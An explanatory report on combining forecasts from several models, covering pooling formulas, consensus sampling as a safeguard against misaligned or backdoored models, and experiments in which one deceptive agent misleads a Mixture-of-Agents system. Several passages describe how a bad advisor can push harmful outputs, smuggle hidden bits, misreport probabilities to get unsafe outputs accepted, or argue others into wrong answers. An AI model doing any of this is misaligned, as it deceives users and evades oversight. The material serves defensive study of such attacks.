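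More accurate scoring helps most when the errors are small and spread over many rounds. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) gives a bound for strongly convex losses in which each feedback error adds an amount proportional to its square. For squared loss, recording an outcome wrongly by δ adds at most 2δ² to the regret bound against the best single advisor. An error of 0.1 on each of 1,000 rounds therefore adds at most 20, and halving the errors would reduce this to 5. The same total error concentrated in 100 rounds, with an error of 1 on each, can add as much as 200, so an advisor that does all its harm on a few unchecked rounds is harder to deal with.

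Neither audits nor better loss functions can reveal a planned betrayal in advance, because the advisor's record may be identical to an honest advisor's until the betrayal. The learner can still cap the advisor's weight or rely on it less for important decisions, though this reduces accuracy somewhat if the advisor is honest.

To detect delayed harm, the machine's owner could test each maintenance policy for two years on a separate machine and count the total cost. This would expose the bad advice but give the learner only one comparison every two years, and logarithmic regret is of little use with so few rounds.

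## Which ways of pooling limit the harm from a bad minority?

A learner can lower a bad advisor's weight, but only after the record shows that the advisor is bad. The formula that combines the advisors' probabilities can give some protection before then, because some formulas respond much less than others to one extreme probability.

### Three pools on one example

Suppose three language models choose between two good answers, A and B, and a harmful one, C. Two ordinary models each give A, B and C probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The third model is misaligned. It can push C by giving the answers probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, or it can block A by giving them probabilities of one in a million, 0.99 and 0.01.

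With equal weights, a linear pool averages the three probabilities for each answer, a logarithmic pool takes the cube root of their product, and a median pool takes the middle one. The logarithmic and median pools then rescale their results to sum to one.

| What the third advisor does | Pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes C | Linear | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pushes C | Logarithmic | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.146 |
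| Pushes C | Median | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 |
| Blocks A | Linear | 0.330 | 0.660 | 0.010 |
| Blocks A | Logarithmic | 0.010 | 0.975 | 0.016 |
| Blocks A | Median | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 |

The linear pool does little to stop a bad advisor from promoting a harmful answer, since one advisor in three can raise that answer's probability to a third. The logarithmic pool resists this better, but because it multiplies probabilities, one advisor can almost eliminate a good answer by giving it a probability near zero, or rule it out completely by giving it exactly zero.

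This veto can protect the user. If either ordinary advisor had given C a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool could never have returned C, whatever probability the misaligned advisor gave it. But every advisor has the same veto, including the misaligned one.

Reducing an advisor's weight doesn't reliably remove its veto. An advisor with weight $w$ that gives an answer probability $p$ multiplies that answer's score by $p^w$. With a weight of 0.1, a probability of one in a million cuts the score only by a factor of four, but a probability of $10^{-60}$ cuts it by a factor of a million. The learner could raise all probabilities below 0.001 to 0.001, so that an advisor with a weight of 1/3 could cut a score by at most a factor of ten. This would also limit how firmly an honest advisor can reject a harmful answer.

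The median pool does best in the table, but only because the two ordinary advisors agree. Suppose instead that one safe advisor gives A a probability of 0.999 and C 0.001, the other safe advisor is certain of B, and the bad advisor is certain of C. The median probability is zero for A, zero for B and 0.001 for C, so after rescaling, the pool always returns C.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a bound that depends on this agreement. The safe advisors' overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe advisor gives each output. It is 1 if their distributions are identical and 0 if no output has positive probability under all of them. If most advisors are safe, the median pool's risk of an unsafe output is at most the sum of the safe advisors' risks divided by their overlap. In the table, the overlap is 1 and the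 bound is 0.02, twice the actual risk. In the example where the pool always returns C, the overlap is 0, so the bound places no limit on the risk.

### Learning weights for a logarithmic pool

Despite the veto, a logarithmic pool can be a good choice when the advisors are honest, because it gives more influence to confident forecasts. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives an example with three outcomes. One advisor has strong evidence against the first outcome, so it gives that outcome 0.04% and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The other advisor does the same for the second outcome. A linear pool gives the third outcome about 50%, while a logarithmic pool gives it about 95%, which makes sense if both advisors are right about the outcome they ruled out.

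Researchers have asked whether a learner can do nearly as well, measured by log loss, as the best fixed weights for a logarithmic pool. The learner must choose its weights before it sees the forecasts. Otherwise it could adjust them each round to imitate another kind of pool, such as a linear one.

If advisors can report any probabilities, no algorithm for weighting a logarithmic pool can guarantee that its regret per round shrinks to zero. Suppose there are two advisors and 1,000 rounds, and the learner gives one advisor at least half the weight in the first round. That advisor gives the actual outcome a probability of $e^{-1000}$, and the other gives it 0.5. The pool's probability is then about $e^{-500}$ or lower, so the learner loses at least 500 nats, while the second advisor loses 0.7. If the second advisor is perfect from then on, the learner can never make up the difference. An equal-weight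 linear pool would have lost only 1.4 nats in that round.

Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that every advisor is calibrated. When a calibrated advisor gives an outcome a probability of 10%, that outcome happens 10% of the time. A disaster like the one above then has probability $e^{-1000}$. More generally, with n possible outcomes, the chance that a calibrated advisor loses ζ nats or more in a round is at most $ne^{-\zeta}$. For a yes/no event, the chance of losing 10 nats or more is below 0.0001.

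The adversary can still see the learner's weights and decide how the advisors' forecasts relate to each other. Even so, Neyman and Roughgarden give an algorithm whose expected regret against the best logarithmic pool grows like √T log T over T rounds. This proves that learning is possible, but the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. With two advisors, yes/no outcomes and the constants in the proof, the bound falls below one nat per round only after about 650 million rounds.

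Calibration is also the wrong assumption for a bad minority, since a misaligned advisor that lies is unlikely to be calibrated. The result extends to advisors that never understate a probability by more than a constant factor, but someone would still have to check that the advisors meet this condition.

Adjusting the forecasts so that every outcome has a minimum probability removes the need to trust the advisors. Log loss is convex in the weights of a logarithmic pool, and the minimum bounds its gradients, so exponentiated gradient works against any adversary. With two advisors, yes/no outcomes and a minimum of 0.001, its regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 810 nats, or 0.08 per round, relative to the best logarithmic pool of the adjusted forecasts.

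### Why a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated

A linear pool gives no advisor a veto, but it doesn't preserve calibration. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated unless all the weight is on one of them.

A short calculation shows why. If advisor k is calibrated, the average of $p_ky$ over many rounds equals the average of $p_k^2$, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A calibrated pool $\bar p=\sum_kw_kp_k$ would have to satisfy the same equation. But

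$$\text{average of }\bar p\,y-\text{average of }\bar p^{\,2}=\text{average of }\sum_k w_k(p_k-\bar p)^2.$$

The right side is the spread from the ambiguity decomposition, which is positive whenever advisors with positive weight disagree. The disagreement that lets a mixture beat the average advisor therefore also makes its forecasts uncalibrated. The pool is too cautious, and outcomes are on average higher than its high forecasts and lower than its low ones.

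In the earlier example of two calibrated advisors with independent evidence, the average forecast is 0.8 when it should be 0.94. Suppose each advisor can also receive opposite evidence and forecast 0.2. When one advisor forecasts 0.8 and the other 0.2, their average is 0.5, which is correct.

Ranjan and Gneiting correct this by passing the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. Setting both of the distribution's parameters to 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. Setting both to 3 turns 0.8 into 0.942 and 0.2 into 0.058, and leaves 0.5 alone. These corrections are almost exactly right for this example. Each advisor alone loses 0.500 nats a round, the linear pool loses 0.429, and the corrected pool loses 0.374.

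The learner has to estimate the two parameters from past outcomes, usually together with the weights. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) covers the method and notes that forecasters still use it less than the plain linear pool.

Pushing forecasts towards 0 or 1 can also make them worse. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, show that linear pooling tends to widen the combined distribution, and say this helps explain why it works well with overconfident advisors, whose own distributions are too narrow. Averaging may already have corrected their overconfidence, and pushing the average towards 0 or 1 would then bring it back.

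The correction can also increase a bad advisor's influence on close decisions. Suppose the honest advisors forecast 0.5 and a misaligned advisor with a weight of 0.1 forecasts 1. The linear pool moves from 0.5 to 0.55, but the corrected forecast moves to 0.593 when both of the correction's parameters are 3. Near 0 and 1, the correction reduces the advisor's influence.

### How consensus sampling works

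Kalai and colleagues designed consensus sampling for models that produce text, code or images. They are particularly concerned with harm that nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as a hidden message in an image or a well-disguised security flaw in a program. The learner chooses a number s of advisors that it is willing to assume are safe, without knowing which ones, and a maximum number of attempts R. Each attempt has three steps:

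1. The learner picks one of the K advisors at random and draws an output y from it.
2. It looks up the probability that each advisor gives to y, and sorts these from lowest to highest as $p_{(1)}(y),\dots,p_{(K)}(y)$.
3. It accepts y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all K:

$$\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_{(i)}(y)}.$$

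If it rejects the output, it tries again. After R rejections it abstains, meaning that it returns no answer.

The denominator is the probability of drawing y in the first place, so the probability of both drawing and accepting y is just the numerator. Let Z be the sum of the numerators over all possible outputs. Each attempt then succeeds with probability Z, and the learner abstains with probability

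$$(1-Z)^R.$$

The risk bound follows from the same fact. For any particular output, the average of the s lowest probabilities can't exceed the average over the s safest advisors. When we add this up over all unsafe outputs, the chance of returning one of them in a single attempt is at most the average risk of those s advisors. With up to R attempts,

$$\text{risk}\ \le\ R\times\text{average risk of the safest }s\text{ advisors}.$$

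If those advisors each have a risk of one in a million and R is 10, consensus sampling's risk is at most one in 100,000. The bound holds whatever the other advisors do. It also holds for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to supply one.

For example, suppose there are three advisors, s = 2, and only output C is unsafe. The two safe advisors give outputs A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the bad one gives them 0, 0 and 1.

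| Output | Chance of drawing it | Average of the two lowest | Chance of accepting it | Chance of returning it in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.25 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.25 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An equal-weight mixture returns C a third of the time, while consensus sampling never does. Because Z is 0.5, consensus sampling abstains with probability $0.5^R$, which is 3% for five attempts and 0.1% for ten. The logarithmic pool fails completely here because every output gets probability zero from at least one advisor.

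The value of s determines how much power each advisor has. With s = 1, only the lowest probability counts, so any advisor can veto an output, and in this example the learner always abstains. With s = 3, the learner accepts every draw and returns C a third of the time, as the mixture does.

Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on this trade-off. With the same advisors and the same s, any method that abstains no more often than this one must have a worse risk guarantee, unless it produces the same distribution of outputs.

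### What a bad advisor can still do

A bad advisor can still influence which safe output the learner returns. If it puts all its probability on B in the example, the learner returns B twice as often as A. Kalai and colleagues bound this influence by showing that consensus sampling produces the same distribution of outputs as a procedure in which the learner draws R outputs from the safe advisors, and the bad advisors can only affect which of them it returns, or make it abstain.

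There are R + 1 possibilities, so a bad advisor can pass on at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of hidden information per answer, or about 3.5 bits when R is 10. But the limit applies to each answer separately, so it allows nearly 3,500 bits over 1,000 answers.

The guarantee also assumes that the learner can see each advisor's true probabilities. Suppose the bad advisor always produces C but reports a probability of zero for it, while the two safe advisors each give it a probability of one in a million. The average of the two lowest reported values is three quarters of the average of all three, so the learner accepts C 75% of the time it comes up. Someone who runs the models can calculate the probabilities directly, but someone who buys answers from outside providers may have to trust the probabilities those providers report.

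At least s advisors must also be safe on the same prompt. To exploit a backdoor, an attacker would have to plant it in more than K − s of the K models. Jailbreaks are harder to stop because some attack prompts work on many models at once, as Kalai and colleagues note.

### The need for overlap

If most advisors are safe, Z is at least the safe advisors' overlap divided by s. With three advisors, s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most $0.9^R$. This bound is 35% for ten attempts and 1% for 44. The extra attempts also multiply the risk bound, so low overlap both weakens the safety guarantee and slows the method.

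Overlap can be tiny for long outputs even when the models agree on everything important. Suppose two safe models write the same advice but choose between two equally good wordings at ten points. At each point, one model uses the first wording 90% of the time and the other uses it 10%. If the choices are independent, the overlap is 0.2 for one point but only about 0.0018 for all ten. If a third, bad advisor never produces any of these texts, the learner would need about 780 attempts for a 50% chance of answering, and the risk bound would be about 780 times the safe models' average risk.

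Real models may do better than this, because a model that continues a text often keeps its style. But Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even models trained by the same method had little overlap. They expect more overlap for short or tightly specified answers, such as yes/no decisions and chemical formulas. For longer outputs, they suggest having a small trusted model write while larger models give it short hints or check the result. They haven't tested these ideas.

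### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested consensus sampling on strings of 64 random bits. One safe source was uniform and the other slightly favoured 1s over 0s. The unsafe source hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits at fixed positions. Over 20,000 trials per setting, consensus sampling suppressed longer secrets more strongly, and allowing more attempts made it abstain less often.

The secret's length matters because safe sources also produce short secrets by chance. If both safe sources were exactly uniform, an equal-weight mixture and consensus sampling, when it answered, would each return a one-bit secret two thirds of the time. With an eight-bit secret, the mixture would return it 34% of the time and consensus sampling 0.8%.

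The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an openly available model that generates images. For 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary images and a third hid a made-up credit card number in its images. The researchers could recover the number from all 150 altered images they generated. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned an altered image, while choosing a source at random would return one a third of the time.

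| Attempts allowed | Abstention in the experiment | Abstention predicted by $0.5^R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% |

The prediction in the last column comes from the example with outputs A, B and C. It applies because both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the altered source gave their images a probability of zero. The experiment therefore avoids the main practical difficulty of finding different models that overlap. With only 30 prompts, finding no altered images is also compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check.

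### A follow-up that always answers

In December 2025, another group proposed reliable consensus sampling, a version that never abstains (*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*). It makes the same R attempts but keeps the rejected outputs. If every attempt fails, it shortlists the rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. For each shortlisted output, it adds up the K − s highest probabilities that advisors gave it, then returns the output with the largest total.

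This final step can choose the output that consensus sampling is meant to exclude. In the example with A, B and C, a single attempt draws and rejects C a third of the time. C is then the only output on the shortlist, so the method returns it and has the same risk as the equal-weight mixture. With two attempts, the risk is 2/9 (about 22%), because C beats any safe output on the shortlist by 1 to 0.5. With three attempts, it is still 9%.

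The paper's risk bound has an extra term for this:

$$R\times\text{average risk of the safe advisors}+(1-Z)^R\times\rho,$$

where ρ is the chance that the final step returns something unsafe. The paper treats the extra term as negligible, which requires a safe majority with enough overlap and a large number of attempts. It also lets the number of advisors grow with the number of attempts. If Z is 0.5, ten attempts are enough to bring the extra term below 0.1%. With the low overlap in the wording example, the method would reach its final step 99% of the time after ten attempts, so the bound would offer almost no protection.

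The experiments used probabilities built from the outputs of three Qwen models for the safe models and altered those probabilities to simulate the unsafe models. Averaged over all settings, consensus sampling returned an output from a safe model 13% of the time and abstained 76% of the time. The new method returned an output from a safe model 77% of the time.

If these are shares of all runs, as the definitions suggest, consensus sampling returned an unsafe model's output in about 12% of runs, and the new method did so in 23%. The new method looks better if we count only the runs that produced an answer, since about half of consensus sampling's answers came from unsafe models. But neither figure measures harm, because an unsafe model's output can be harmless, and consensus sampling is designed to accept such outputs when safe models would also have produced them.

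*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* adds a feedback rule. When someone later judges an answer unsafe, then on similar tasks the learner stops using the model that gave that answer the highest probability. The rule identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy in the simulations, but it requires someone to recognise an unsafe answer afterwards, and consensus sampling was designed for harms that nobody may be able to recognise.

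### Disagreement helps a mixture but prevents consensus

A mixture gains accuracy when its advisors disagree, but consensus sampling needs them to agree. Suppose two safe advisors answer a yes/no question and give "yes" probabilities of p and q. The squared loss of their averaged prediction is (p − q)²/4 lower than the average of their individual squared losses. The overlap between their distributions, which measures their agreement, is 1 − |p − q|. The last column of the table adds a third advisor that puts all its probability on a harmful output, with s = 2.

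| Difference between p and q | Squared loss saved by averaging | Overlap | Abstention after ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 5.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 35% |

The conflict is sharpest when only one advisor is right. Suppose two general-purpose models give the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.01 and a specialist model gives it 0.9, and all three put the remaining probability on the same wrong diagnosis. An equal-weight linear pool gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.31, a logarithmic pool 0.09 and a median pool 0.01. Consensus sampling with s = 2 returns the correct diagnosis in 2% of its answers.

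The learner can't use the probabilities alone to tell a specialist from a saboteur. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST approved. They say it looked like the best design available, but years later it turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

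A track record can help the learner recognise the specialist. If a linear pool learns to give the specialist 90% of the weight, the pool's probability for the correct diagnosis rises to 0.81. Consensus sampling has no weights, so a good record doesn't give an advisor more influence, and a bad advisor can't build up influence to misuse later. Learned mixtures therefore suit forecasts that the learner can score regularly, where one bad answer does limited damage. Consensus sampling suits tasks such as writing security-critical code, where a flaw may never show up in the scores and no answer is better than a dangerous one.

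## What do experiments with pooled language models show?

Pools of language models usually do better than their average member but often do worse than their best one, mainly because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Many of the pools researchers have tested aren't mixtures in the mathematical sense, so the regret guarantees don't cover them.

### Which systems form a mixture

A system forms a mixture if it takes a weighted average of its members' forecasts, or of the probabilities they give to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is then a known function of the weights, so a learner can use the algorithms already described to adjust them after each outcome.

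Some systems instead average the models' logits, the scores a model computes before turning them into probabilities. This produces a logarithmic pool. A majority vote and a router, which chooses one model for each question, both return one of the members' answers.

In synthesis, a language model reads the other models' answers and writes its own. Suppose three models forecast 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Every mixture of these forecasts lies between 0.2 and 0.9, but a fourth model that reads the reasoning behind them might find a flaw in all three arguments and forecast 0.05. No fixed set of weights describes what the fourth model does, so nothing limits how far one persuasive text can move its answer.

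| Method | What the user gets | Do the regret theorems for mixtures apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging forecasts or token probabilities | A linear pool | Yes |
| Averaging logits | A logarithmic pool | Only with extra assumptions |
| Majority vote or routing | One member's answer | No |
| Synthesis | A new answer | No |

If a synthesis system produces forecasts, a learner can still add it to a pool as one more advisor alongside the system's own members, and the guarantees hold for that larger pool.

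### Temperature forecasts as a comparison

The French temperature study shows how well a true mixture can work when outcomes arrive every day. Pfitzner and colleagues used four online algorithms to pool eleven forecasts.

Most of the algorithms' success came from trying to match the best mixture rather than the best single advisor. When they scored each advisor on its own loss, their errors ranged from 1.26 to 1.38 °C, the highest being slightly above the best single advisor's 1.37 °C. All four algorithms' errors fell to 1.24 or 1.25 °C, close to the best fixed mixture's 1.23 °C, when they instead scored each advisor on whether it would move the mixture in the right direction, as exponentiated gradient does. With this scoring, they beat the best single advisor by a statistically significant margin at every station and forecast horizon. The best fixed mixture was still significantly better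 than each algorithm in 68% to 80% of cases.

The algorithms also beat a method from the US National Weather Service, which had an error of 1.31 °C. That method first corrects each forecast for its recent bias, then gives more weight to the forecasts with the smallest recent errors.

Discarding old data did not help on average. The algorithms still beat the best single advisor when they used only the last 60 days, but longer windows gave lower errors. A 500-day window was too long to help during the ten-day episode at Chamonix.

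These conditions favour a mixture. The advisors included different physical models, and each series had more than three years of daily outcomes. Experiments with language models usually use a few hundred questions and fixed weights.

### Averaging estimates from language models

In their forecasting test, Aitchison and colleagues averaged the probabilities of five language models and found gains of at most a few points on a 100-point scale. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) averaged numerical estimates instead, in a much larger experiment reported in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 Fermi problems, which require rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up.

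Each pool averaged the logarithms of the estimates, so it is a true mixture on the logarithmic scale. The experiments measured error in orders of magnitude and capped it at five. The questions were hard for these models. Depending on the model, a single answer was wrong by a factor of more than 100 on 30% to 63% of the questions.

The study separates the error of answer k to question j into three parts:

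$$e_{jk}=\mu+c_j+u_{jk}.$$

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, $c_j$ is the extra error that all its answers to question j share, and $u_{jk}$ is the error specific to one answer. Averaging more answers from the same model reduces only $u_{jk}$. For the typical model, the shared part $c_j$ accounted for 91% of the variance.

The correlation floor therefore leaves little to gain. With a correlation of 0.906, thirty answers from one model are worth

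$$\frac{30}{1+29\times0.906}\approx1.1$$

independent answers. In the experiment, averaging thirty answers reduced the typical model's error by 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

Mixing different models helped more, because the correlation between single answers from different models was only 0.59. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried all 4,928 teams of two to five models, averaging five answers per team. A mixed team's error was typically 6.3% lower than the average error of teams that used only one of its models. But no mixed team was significantly better than five answers from the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. The closest team combined gpt-oss-20b with one other model, and its error was slightly but significantly higher.

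This doesn't rule out a gain from better weights. Every model in a mixed team supplied at least one of the five answers, so each had a weight of at least 0.2. As a rough check, suppose the errors average zero, the second model's typical error is 1.35 times the best model's, and the correlation between their errors is 0.65. These values are close to the study's figures when extreme errors count for less. The best weight on the second model is then about 0.11, which lowers the mean squared error by only 1.4% compared with using the best model alone. Equal weights would raise it by 14%.

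The models also shared biases that averaging can't remove. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, switching at around two million. Correcting each model's estimates with a formula fitted to known answers increased the typical error reduction for teams of thirty from 1.5% to 4.3%. The correction removed the overall bias but not the errors specific to each question.

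Letting the models read each other's answers made them agree without making them much more accurate. After three rounds of answers in teams of five, the spread within a team had fallen by 93%, but the final error was only 2.1% below a single answer's. In a second set of runs, models that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's improved by at least as much.

These results come from models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, with extended reasoning switched off. Averaging may help more when a model's answers vary more between attempts. On 15 questions about objects in containers, averaging 30 answers from gpt-oss-20b reduced its error by 22%.

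### Voting usually loses to the best model

When models vote, the weaker ones can outvote the best. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to choose it.

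Voting can beat the best single model if the voters are well chosen. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of 359 bioengineering questions, the best five-model vote scored 92.5%, compared with 90.0% for the best single model. One member of the team was a very small model that presumably made different mistakes from the others. However, the researchers chose the team using the same questions they scored it on, so its advantage of about nine questions is likely to shrink on new ones.

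Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied these limits with up to 67 models, including some of the strongest available in mid-2026. For every set of three models from a group of 15, he compared a majority vote with the best of the three. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points worse on a hard set of questions and 2 points worse on an easier one.

Diversity helped when the models were about equally good. Chen compared votes among different models of similar accuracy with votes among repeated answers from the best of those models. With three answers per vote, the different models scored about 2.7 points higher on average. On a set of mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant.

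No vote or router can be right when every model is wrong, and all 67 models failed on 17 of the 330 problems that Chen used from MATH-500, a mathematics test. A perfect router could therefore have scored 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best model. But on an easier set of questions, the best of four practical routers achieved only about 9% of the possible gain, which was too small to distinguish from zero. One of the four was a language model given a description of each model's strengths, and it chose the same model every time.

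This ceiling doesn't apply to averaged probabilities. Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to answers A, B and C, and another assigns them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The averages are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so B ranks first even though neither model ranked it first. A learner with access to the models' probabilities can therefore sometimes be right when all their first choices are wrong.

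### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
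| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but using models from different companies did not eliminate these shared errors. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers and similar designs. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The pattern was similar for newer models in the Colombian law test, which chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

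Agreement on wrong answers differs from the correlation in the squared-loss formulas because it ignores how often only one model is wrong. But it matters directly for voting, since wrong votes do the most damage when they all go to the same option. A version of the correlation floor also limits the gain from adding more models, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves for models that are all equally correlated.

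Pairwise figures can still understate how often a large group fails together. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 of Chen's language models would fail on about 2% of the MATH-500 problems, but they failed together on 5%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. This problem doesn't arise for averaged predictions under squared loss, because the mixture's error depends only on the advisors' individual errors and the products of pairs of errors.

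The format of the questions also matters. On 79 difficult science questions from the GPQA-Diamond test, Chen found almost no cases where every model was wrong when the questions were multiple choice. When he removed the options and asked the models to write their own answers, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong. With many models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly.

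Shared mistakes cause a further problem if the learner uses a language model to score its advisors. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overrates models that are less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes. It underrates models that are more accurate than itself. A learner using this feedback could therefore move weight away from its best advisor while its measured regret stayed low.

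### Mixture-of-Agents compared with resampling one model

Despite its name, Mixture-of-Agents is a form of synthesis. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged several models in layers. The models in each layer read all the answers from the previous layer before writing their own. Using only openly available models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a language-model judge prefers a system's answers to a reference model's. GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5%.

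In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared combining answers from six different models with combining six answers from the best of those models. The same model wrote the final answer in both cases. On AlpacaEval, the best model scored 53.1% with a single answer, the six models together scored 59.1%, and the best model's six combined answers scored 65.7%. Combining answers helped more when they all came from the best model, so a gain from combining different models' answers doesn't by itself show that the differences between the models caused it.

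The study also used three small models that specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics. The table shows accuracy on a test of each skill. The same general-purpose model wrote the final answer for every team.

| Test | Best single model | Best of 13 mixed teams | Six answers from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| Code (CRUX) | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
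| Mathematics (MATH) | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

On code and mathematics, even the best mixed team did worse than the specialist alone. A mixture that averages its advisors can always match the best one, but synthesis can lose accuracy even when it uses only that advisor's answers. When the general-purpose model read only the mathematics specialist's answers, its accuracy was about a point lower than the specialist's own. When the specialist also wrote the final answer, accuracy was 69.8%.

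Mixing helped slightly when the system didn't know which skill a question required. On the three tests combined, the best mixed team scored 60.0%, compared with 59.7% for six answers from the model with the best overall average. When the system knew each question's type and could resample the right specialist, it scored at least 62.7%.

Li, Lin and colleagues also measured how a team's accuracy depended on its members' average quality and on the diversity of their answers. Both improved accuracy, but quality had the larger effect on all three tests. On code, a typical increase in quality raised accuracy about three times as much as a typical increase in diversity.

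### One deceptive agent among seven

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested what happens when one member of a Mixture-of-Agents system tries to mislead the others. Three models answered first, three more read those answers and wrote their own, and a seventh read the second group's answers and wrote the final one.

On AlpacaEval, the system scored 49.2% when all its models were honest and 37.9% when the researchers told one of the second-layer models to argue for misleading conclusions. The final model scored 38.1% on its own, so one deceptive model removed the whole benefit of the system.

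The effect was larger in a reading test with 500 hard questions about long passages. The final model couldn't see the passage and had to rely on the other models' arguments. In the most severe case, the researchers split the passage among the agents. They gave each truthful agent the right answer and asked it to argue for that answer without stating it. The deceptive agent argued for a wrong answer and against the right one. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%. Without any help, the final model scored 37.9%.

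Two of the three agents in the second layer had the right answer. If each agent had voted for its own answer, the majority would have been right every time, and choosing one of the three at random would have been right about two thirds of the time. The final model had only the agents' arguments, and it was less accurate than either of these much simpler rules.

The system resisted deceptive agents better when all the agents except the final model had the full passage, and when the final model was larger. The table shows accuracy for three sizes of Llama 3.1 as the final model when the deceptive agents argued against the right answer.

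| Final model's parameters | No help | No deceptive agents | One of six | Three of six | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 32.7% | 98.2% | 71.8% | 23.0% | 4.4% |
| 70 billion | 46.2% | 97.4% | 87.8% | 39.2% | 8.2% |
| 405 billion | 45.9% | 99.0% | 91.8% | 43.0% | 8.4% |

Most of the improvement came between 8 and 70 billion parameters. With three deceptive agents, even the largest model did slightly worse than it would have by guessing without help. On AlpacaEval, a larger final model gave no clear protection, and one deceptive agent did about the same damage at every size.

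A stronger deceptive agent could do more harm. In the AlpacaEval system, making one agent deceptive instead of honest lowered the score by 7.0 points when a model with 8 billion parameters filled that position, and by 11.3 points when a model with 405 billion did. The advisor that would be most useful if honest can therefore also be the most dangerous if it is misaligned.

All these models date from 2024, and newer models may be harder to mislead. But newer deceptive agents would also be more capable, so the results don't show which side would benefit more from progress.

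### What the defences recovered

Removing the deceptive agent improved accuracy even when its part of the passage was also removed. In the most severe case, accuracy rose by 45 percentage points. The harm therefore came mainly from the misleading text rather than the missing information.

It is hard to know which agent to remove, so Wolf and colleagues tried four defences that don't need this information. The simplest effective one, Cluster & Filter, turns each second-layer answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts the answers into two groups by similarity, and discards the smaller group. Dropout & Cluster runs the final model on different subsets of the answers and filters the results in the same way. Of the other two defences, one takes a majority vote over those results, and the other tells the final model which answers belong together.

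| Defence | Reading test | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No deceptive agent | 92% | 49.2% |
| One deceptive agent, no defence | 44% | 37.9% |
| Dropout & Vote | 61% | not applicable |
| Cluster & Prompt | 55% | not tested |
| Dropout & Cluster | 80% | 50.1% |
| Cluster & Filter | 82% | 50.2% |

The two best defences recovered all of the lost performance on AlpacaEval and about three quarters or more of it in the reading test. But they assume that honest answers resemble each other and outnumber the deceptive ones. With three answers and two groups, Cluster & Filter normally discards one answer even when all the agents are honest. It would also discard a correct answer that only one specialist gave, a weakness it shares with consensus sampling.

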